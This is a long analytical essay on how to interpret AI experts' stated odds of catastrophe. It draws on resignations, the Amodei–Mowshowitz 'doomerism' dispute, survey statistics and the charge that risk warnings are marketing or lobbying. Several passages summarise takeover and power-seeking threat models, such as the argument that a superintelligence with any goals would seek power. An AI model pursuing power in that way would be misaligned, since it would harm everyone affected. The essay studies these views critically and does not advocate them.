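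The condition in the title doesn't make them optimists overall, however. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* in September 2026, Soares described literally everyone on the planet dying and said he thought it was "the most likely outcome". Suppose he puts the chance of extinction at 95 percent if someone builds superintelligence. For extinction by that route to be more likely than not, he would also have to think there was at least a 53 percent chance that someone will build it before people know how to do so safely. He could have meant something weaker, since the most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability below half. Either way, he doesn't seem to regard the condition as remote.

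### A minority risk as a reason to quit

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining at the two companies, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, his departure was unusual because most prominent researchers who had left with public warnings had worked on safety, while he had worked on making models more capable.

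CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* takes its figure from Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at Anthropic. Coxon himself was less precise. He told TIME that it had taken him some time to absorb emotionally that there was "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that he told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die soon if AI progress didn't slow down. The second statement sounds more alarming, but it applies only if progress doesn't slow down.

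International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models were not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He did expect it to come under pressure to cut corners as the race went on. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he also had plans for a future in which the worst did not happen, and might then work for an auditing or transparency agency.

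Someone can resign over the risk of a disaster without thinking it more likely than not. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10 percent chance of killing them all amounts to 830 million deaths on average. One researcher is responsible for only a small part of that, but if his work raises the probability of extinction by even a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, it causes 830 deaths on average. Most people would leave a job they believed did that much harm, even if they were confident that AI would turn out well.

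The same arithmetic can also give someone a reason to stay. If Hubinger's work on alignment lowers the probability by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, his leaving would mean 830 more expected deaths. He and Coxon could agree exactly about the odds and still be right to make opposite choices, because Hubinger was working to make models safer and Coxon to make them more powerful. They may also disagree about whether alignment work at a racing company lowers the risk. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

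So whether a person resigns or stays reveals little about the odds they have in mind. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues shared his fears but had accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was describing people who had kept their jobs. Coxon told the BBC that a few of his peers were considering buying land in case rapid progress made society unstable, but he also said that AI researchers "genuinely want to see the upside", such as cures for diseases.

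Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking "your AC guy" about climate change. He is partly right, since people who train models can see how quickly the models are improving but have no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. The objection is weaker against Hubinger, whose job is to study how models go wrong, or against Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the week Coxon resigned.

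Christiano also shows that one person can hold several forecasts. Fortune (2023) quoted him giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and a nearly 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He apparently counted some outcomes in which most people survive as doom. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) quoted him saying that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. A journalist could truthfully report that Christiano thinks disaster is unlikely, that it is about as likely as not, or that he expects it.

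### Comparing the numbers

| Who and when | Stated odds | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years |
| Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover, with many or most humans dead | None stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | Extinction | 10 years |

Ord and Hubinger gave nearly the same estimate, but Hubinger's is much more alarming because it covers a decade rather than a century. Spread evenly, a 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year over a decade and about 0.1 percent a year over a century. Hubinger's event is also narrower, since the existential catastrophe in Ord's estimate can leave survivors. Amodei gave the highest figure in the table but may still be the least worried of the four, since "really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction.

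All of these figures are below 50 percent, and so are the estimates that Axios gives for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 percent) and Elon Musk (as high as 20 percent). None of them shows that the person who gave it expects catastrophe. Some of these people may still not be outcome optimists, because most of them have not said how likely they think lesser harms are.

Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it like a one in ten chance that a plane will crash. An engineer can estimate the risk of a crash from records of earlier flights, but a researcher's 10 percent for extinction is a judgment, and another well-informed person might say 1 percent or 60 percent. This makes the number less reliable but not less frightening, because the true risk could as easily be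 higher as lower.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to all such claims. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. No observation will show whether 10 percent was the right figure for an event that can happen only once. Some of the forecasts behind the figures are easier to check. Amodei gave 6 to 12 months for a swarm that could take over the internet, a period that ends in September 2027, and Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of that year. If forecasts like these turn out to be wrong, that would be a reason to trust the same people's longer-range odds less.

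### The quarrel over "doomerism"

Writers who worry about AI disagree about which of them are too gloomy. In July 2025, the host of Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* introduced Amodei as a guest who would "fire back" at people who called him a doomer. Six months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticized others for "doomerism" and made avoiding it his first rule for discussing risk. He defines it as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, and more generally as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that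 by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, replied that Amodei was clearly using the word "as a slur". He thought "quasi-religious" had the same effect, lowering the status of anyone much more worried than Amodei. He argued that any honest account of powerful AI will sound like science fiction, and pointed out that Amodei had opened his own essay with a scene from a film about aliens. Mowshowitz blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and partly on the passage of time, because people take still being alive as a sign that the warnings were overblown. He conceded that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been a mistake.

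Neither man offers much evidence about what caused the backlash, and both could be partly right. Mowshowitz has the better case on the word itself. Amodei's first definition fits very few people. Yudkowsky's 2022 post meets it, if taken at face value, but the book three years later doesn't, because its authors think humanity can stop. That leaves the second definition, which is about tone. When one label covers both a forecast and a tone, readers can dismiss the forecast because of the tone.

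They also disagree about whether the classic argument for catastrophe depends on an AI having a single goal. Amodei thinks that it assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal, and that real models instead have a humanlike mix of motivations. Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes Yudkowsky, who says writers imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because one goal makes the explanation simpler. Yudkowsky argues that the result would be the same if it wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, because power would help it get any of them.

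Yudkowsky's answer shows that having many goals doesn't make an AI safe, but humanlike motivations may still help, because they also include scruples about how to pursue a goal. Mowshowitz expects this complexity to disappear as AI becomes more capable, leaving a system that simply does whatever is most effective. Amodei distrusts predictions of that kind because he has seen many neat theories about AI behaviour turn out wrong. If Mowshowitz is right, the good behaviour of present models is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. This disagreement probably explains much of the difference between their forecasts.

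Mowshowitz was more worried about AI than Amodei was, but expected it to advance more slowly. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10 percent.

In December 2026, on his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz reviewed the second part of Amodei's essay on slowing down. He wrote that his biggest frustration with Amodei's essays was that Amodei felt obliged to open with AI's great potential and the claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz thought Amodei asserted this claim without really arguing for it. He added that Amodei had to believe that care and competence could make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's decision to join the race.

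Mowshowitz is right that a hopeful opening is not an argument, though a belief can be convenient and still be true. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, largely because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. An answer would separate Amodei's doubts about whether a pause could work from his confidence that companies can build AI safely.

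## What surveys of AI experts show

Journalists quote well-known researchers, often because their views are striking. Surveys also reach researchers whom nobody interviews. But a survey can show whether the same people fear catastrophe and hope for a good outcome only if it asks each person about both and reports how the answers combine, which few surveys do.

Some early surveys covered small groups or asked a different question. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew on a survey he conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, later published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Etzioni's 2016 survey asked when superintelligence would arrive, which reveals little about whether people think it would be good.

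### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The best evidence comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. It is old by AI standards but is still a common benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the survey's results with the answers of 241 language models.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) responded. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part.

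In one question, researchers were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

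Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these "net optimists", 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59 percent of net pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

Someone can be a net optimist without being an outcome optimist. A person who puts 40 percent on good outcomes, 35 percent on neutral ones and 25 percent on bad ones thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, but doesn't think the effects will probably be good.

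Most of the researchers who saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction were net optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave such an outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Net optimists made up 68 percent of respondents, and 48 percent of them gave it at least that chance, which is about 33 percent of all respondents. Net optimists were therefore about 57 percent of the worried group (33 out of 58).

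Worry was still some evidence of pessimism. About 78 percent of respondents who were not net optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, compared with 48 percent of net optimists, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Learning that a researcher gave such an estimate therefore lowers the probability that they are a net optimist from 68 to 57 percent. A higher estimate would probably be stronger evidence. About one respondent in ten put the chance at 25 percent or more, and presumably a smaller share of them were net optimists.

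The researchers also asked a random subset of respondents whether society should give more priority to AI safety research, and 70 percent said yes. The share should be about the same among all respondents. Since 68 percent of respondents were net optimists, at least about 38 percent (68 + 70 − 100) must have been net optimists who also wanted more safety research. Not all of them necessarily feared a catastrophe, because the survey's examples of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and finding policies to maximise AI's public benefits.

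Hope and fear also changed separately over time. Between the 2016 and 2022 versions of the survey, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent to 10 percent, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent.

Respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For example, 73 percent said that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers don't show whether respondents thought this scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both.

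### Means and medians

Besides the question about good and bad outcomes, each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The results appear in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of the same paper:

| What might cause the disaster | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
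| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. A headline like "AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 16 percent" uses the mean, so it doesn't describe a typical respondent. The median answer was about 5 percent.

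A mean above 10 percent also doesn't show that most of a group expects things to go badly. In the three invented groups of ten researchers below, any probability not assigned to extinction or a good outcome goes to lesser harms.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | Eight say 5%, two say 50% | All say 14% | All say 14% |
| Chance of a good outcome | The eight say 70%, the two say 30% | All say 70% | All say 36% |
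| Mean chance of extinction | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Median chance of extinction | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Members who expect a good outcome | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The mean is the same in all three groups. The median is different in group A but the same in groups B and C, even though everyone in B expects a good outcome and nobody in C does. To tell B and C apart, a survey also needs questions about good outcomes and lesser harms.

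### How wording changes the answer

The answers to the three extinction questions are inconsistent. Any disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than a disaster caused by AI advances in general. Yet the median probability for the loss-of-control disaster was twice as high, both in 2023 and in the previous year's survey. This looks like the conjunction fallacy again, with the named cause making the disaster more believable.

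Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a lower probability when they had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. The mean was 9 percent, even though they were told to assume that very capable machines would exist. Seeing the other four outcomes may have reminded them that many outcomes were possible.

Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and gave their answers as "1 in X".

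In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reason to think that many respondents who wrote "5%" see a real risk rather than a tiny one. But it doesn't show that they could tell a 5 percent risk from a 3 percent one, and the finding that 48 percent of net optimists gave at least 5 percent depends on that distinction. It is safer to conclude that a large share of the optimists took the possibility of disaster seriously than to rely on the exact figure.

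The respondents are also experts on AI, not forecasting. Their estimate of the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of being feasible moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2023 they put the automation of all occupations at 2116, 69 years after that, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Their answers are good evidence of what researchers believed, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

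### Who chooses to answer

Because 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond, the survey could misrepresent the field if net optimists were more or less willing to take part than others. Even if they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still be a majority, with a true share of about 52 percent instead of 68. If they were half as likely to respond, their true share would be about 81 percent.

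Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the biggest difference they found. But industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, 5 percent.

People who already worry about extinction are unlikely to have produced the result, even if they were keener to answer. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Grace reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent among those who had thought about the subject little or very little.

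A less carefully chosen sample can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first extinction question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the surveys differed in other ways too. The Harvard question asked about "unimpeded" AI advances and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

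Other groups have been much less worried. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 0.38 percent.

### Surveys since 2024

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts, conducted between August and October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Of these experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

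When Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 47 percent of the experts were more excited than concerned and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Because the question compares excitement with concern, the answers can't be used to distinguish someone who feels both strongly from someone who feels neither.

Pew's other results show that some experts were both hopeful and worried. Fifty-six percent expected AI to be good for the country, and 70 percent were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26 percent must have held both views (56 plus 70, minus 100), and as many as 56 percent could have. But worrying about inaccurate information is very different from fearing extinction, so these figures are weak evidence about people who fear a catastrophe.

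Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The experts tended to fall into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and one that saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Those who saw AI as a tool were less familiar with AI safety ideas and less worried about catastrophe. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people go looking for them.

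The clusters were only tendencies. In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. They may have thought the risk was smaller than people say but still large enough to work on. None of Field's nine statements concerned AI's benefits, so the answers don't show how many of the worried experts expected a good outcome. The response rate was about 10 percent, which makes the exact shares uncertain.

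The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts and 69.8 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

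The panel then considered risks in a survey that began in May and benefits in another that began in June. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the first in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the second in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many of the forecasts were conditional on how fast AI advances by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

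| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 10% |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The experts expected faster progress to bring both more danger and better health. A person who agreed with these medians would become both more worried and more hopeful on learning that AI was advancing quickly. The rapid scenario also looks more relevant than it once did. In the April and May survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR reported that one model had reached 3.1 hours.

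The experts also gave a median estimate of a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. People can expect such a disaster and still be optimistic about AI overall, just as they can be sure there will be more plane crashes and still think aviation does more good than harm.

However, the institute's posts give separate medians for risks and benefits, so they don't show whether the experts who expected the largest gains in life expectancy also saw a high risk of catastrophe, or whether some experts were hopeful and others afraid. The institute could probably find out, because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. It has already matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters to see how their views of AI's impact changed over nine months.

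Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error in how the institute first worded its report of one result. The question behind that result involved predicting other people's judgments. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

### Belief and emphasis

These surveys measure what experts believe, not how much they stress the risks. The 57 percent of worried researchers who were net optimists may rarely have mentioned their worries in public, and the researchers who did may have been more pessimistic than the rest.

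In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of extinction or disempowerment of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. If people who think more about the subject also write more about it, those who stress risk are probably somewhat more worried than their colleagues, though typically far from expecting extinction. But people who think a lot about AI's social effects don't necessarily stress its dangers, since they might spend years thinking about the benefits.

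A person's job is a better guide to how much they stress the risks. About ten of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, and they disagreed much more strongly than the others with the claim that catastrophic risks were overstated. Yet most of them wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", even though they could have answered that people should never build it. That suggests they thought a good outcome was possible. But ten people are too few to represent a profession, and most had come through the same fellowship programme in Cambridge.

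*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which AI risks deserved priority. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked at a leading AI company. Their ranking doesn't show whether they expect AI to turn out well, just as an engineer's list of failure modes doesn't show whether the engineer expects the design to fail.

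A survey could directly test whether AI researchers who stress risk more are also more pessimistic. Surveyors could take a random sample of researchers, measure the share of each person's publications and talks that dealt with risk, and ask each to divide 100 percent among good, neutral and bad outcomes. They could then compare the forecasts of people in similar jobs who differed in how much they stressed risk. The results would provide estimates of the likelihood ratios that listeners otherwise have to guess, such as how much more likely pessimists are than others to stress risk.

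## Whether risk talk is marketing or lobbying

Unlike survey respondents, who have little to gain from sounding worried, executives who warn about AI in public may want something from the customers, investors and legislators who hear them. Some critics therefore explain the warnings without assuming that the speakers expect disaster or have considered where effort does the most good. These critics accuse executives of advertising their products, inviting rules that will hurt competitors, or frightening people for undisclosed reasons.

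### Danger as a selling point

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's sales claims and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who says that a social network can control how people vote has accepted what the company tells its advertisers. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar complaint about AI. In their view, people who promise salvation from AI and people who fear extinction both assume that the machines are, or soon will be, immensely powerful.

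On this reading, the speaker is too optimistic about what the technology can do. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei calls himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast". The same profile reports that others see him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down and shut out the competition. Someone can be pessimistic and also want to make money, but a sales motive makes their warnings weaker evidence of pessimism.

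A warning can work as an advertisement. A company that calls its model too good at breaking into computers for general release is also telling banks that the model could find the weaknesses in their systems. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* traces the habit back to 2019, when OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Amodei led the research team that built it. The fear looks excessive now, but OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise at the time. It did need money, though, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars that July.

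Tech Trenches adds that every such warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September, ten days before Anthropic released a new model, and the second on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Between the essays, Anthropic also filed publicly for the share sale on 26 October and released two more models on 9 November. But 69 of the 80 days from the first essay to the second fell within eleven days of at least one of these four events, so an essay published on a random date would probably have looked suspicious too.

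The filing is a better test of whether risk talk is marketing, because in it Anthropic addressed investors directly. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* found "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among them. SpaceX used only 38 pages to list its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the length of Anthropic's list doesn't necessarily show that the company was using danger to sell shares, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee of Columbia Law School explains that once the regulator has signed off on the disclosures, they limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes.

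In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". He thought the company was trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Toning down the danger for investors would be odd if fear were Anthropic's best sales pitch.

### Rules that favour the leaders

In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared the push to regulate AI to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they would profit from selling it illegally. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source models. Economists call this regulatory capture, where an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

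Lobbying for safety rules can help a large AI company against smaller rivals because many of the costs of obeying a rule are the same for both. Suppose that tests, audits and resident inspectors cost every developer $100 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so it would pay a little more than half a day's revenue. A rival with annual revenue of $200 million would pay half its revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this argument against Amodei's proposals and suggests that open-source models could be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business.

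The law that Amodei outlined in November would cover only companies whose models are the most advanced or close to it. A start-up selling an appointment-booking assistant to dentists would have no compliance costs, but one trying to catch up with Anthropic would bear them in full. The accusation of lobbying therefore still applies, but more narrowly.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called that a convenient line for people who want AI to go faster. After years of weighing what companies say, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

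In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his response at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. In his view, they would earn goodwill by doing so, and if they didn't, everyone would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

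One way to test whether a company's warnings about AI risk are sincere is to see whether it would slow down alone. Slowing down would be evidence of sincerity, because the company would be giving up something that a mere lobbyist would want to keep. But a refusal would show little, since even a sincere company might reasonably fear that a rival would overtake it and leave the world no safer. The two companies could agree to stop together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked the government for a waiver.

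Critics on the other side accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been showing to people in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the government would have needed a federal judge's order to halt a model, and could have sought one only if the model was about to cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. This is lobbying, and it may well serve Anthropic's interests, but a company doesn't need to frighten anyone to ask for lenient rules. Critics who treat both strict and lenient proposals as proof of capture should say what proposal from Anthropic would be evidence against capture.

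Dave Karpf makes a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. That isn't decisive, because someone who believes a careful company at the front makes everyone safer has a reason to raise money for it. But Karpf's main conclusion, that the industry should not design its own regulation, holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

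### Huang's accusation

In January 2026, Jensen Huang said on the podcast No Priors that AI executives who asked governments for more regulation had deeply conflicted intentions and were advocating for themselves. He also complained that gloomy talk was discouraging investment in AI. Huang was then running Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. He resigned in November 2026, according to the company.

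In September he went further, telling CBS that claims about the end of the world made no sense to him, given who was making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He said he did not know their motives, but suggested that the companies wanted relief from laws that already applied to them. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he has also suggested that some of the talk is meant to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry.

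Huang infers a dishonest motive for the warnings because he sees no honest one. To support that inference, he would have to rule out that the speakers believe what they are saying, and many people with no AI company to promote believe something similar. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

He also told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. That claim covers only one date, and he may be very nearly right about it. Three days later, Scribner reported his objection that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent was "not grounded on science". Hinton would partly agree, since he has described such estimates as a "wild guess". But a 0 percent estimate needs at least as much support as a 10 percent one. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change the estimate of someone who starts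 at exactly zero, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

Huang had commercial interests on both sides. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, notes that AI at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, but that a rush to defend against rogue AI agents would sell chips too. A week after the CBS interview was in the news, Nvidia launched a platform for keeping agents under control. Huang had publicly rebuked Amodei for calling for limits on chip exports to China, yet Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic's private placement (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A cynic could therefore have found a commercial motive for whatever Huang said. The same applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in the start-ups that regulation might burden.

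### Warnings before there was a product

The sales motive also doesn't explain how the warnings began. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Bostrom published his paper on existential risks in 2002, and Yudkowsky was warning about AI from a small non-profit institute long before companies sold chatbots. Amodei's paper on AI accidents appeared in 2016, while Anthropic did not exist until 2021 and launched Claude in early 2023. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls Amodei "mostly honest" partly because Amodei was calling for safety rules long before he had the power to impose any.

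Academics and charities can also gain from warning about AI. Andreessen suggested in his essay that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger, and a frightening book can sell better than a reassuring one. But these rewards were small when Yudkowsky began warning about AI, and a clever person who wanted money or fame had easier ways to get them. This history is weaker evidence about motives today, because a company can repeat an argument that others made sincerely once it becomes useful. Baptists and bootleggers can then support the same law for different reasons.

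### What a sincere company would do differently

Insincere people can talk as easily as sincere ones. Economists look instead for costly signals, which are actions worth taking only for someone who has the quality in question. In 1973 Michael Spence showed how employers could infer from a degree that a job applicant was able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found the degree harder to get.

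Suppose one AI company sincerely fears its own technology and another only pretends to. Each is considering whether to delay its next model. In this invented example, a company loses 2 units from a short delay and 8 from a long one. If outsiders believe it acted out of fear, it gains goodwill, recruits and influence worth 5 units. The sincere company also values the extra safety for its own sake.

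| | Gain from being believed | Value it places on the safety | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay, pretender | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Short delay, sincere company | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Long delay, pretender | 5 | 0 | 8 | −3 |
| Long delay, sincere company | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Both companies gain from a short delay, so outsiders who see one can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The pretender would lose 3 units from a long delay even if everyone believed it was sincere. Only the sincere company would choose a long delay, so its likelihood ratio is very high.

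Altman gave an example of a statement about risk that required little sacrifice. On 12 September he told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares in 2026, because "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad time to do so. Hindustan Times points out that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

### The delayed training run

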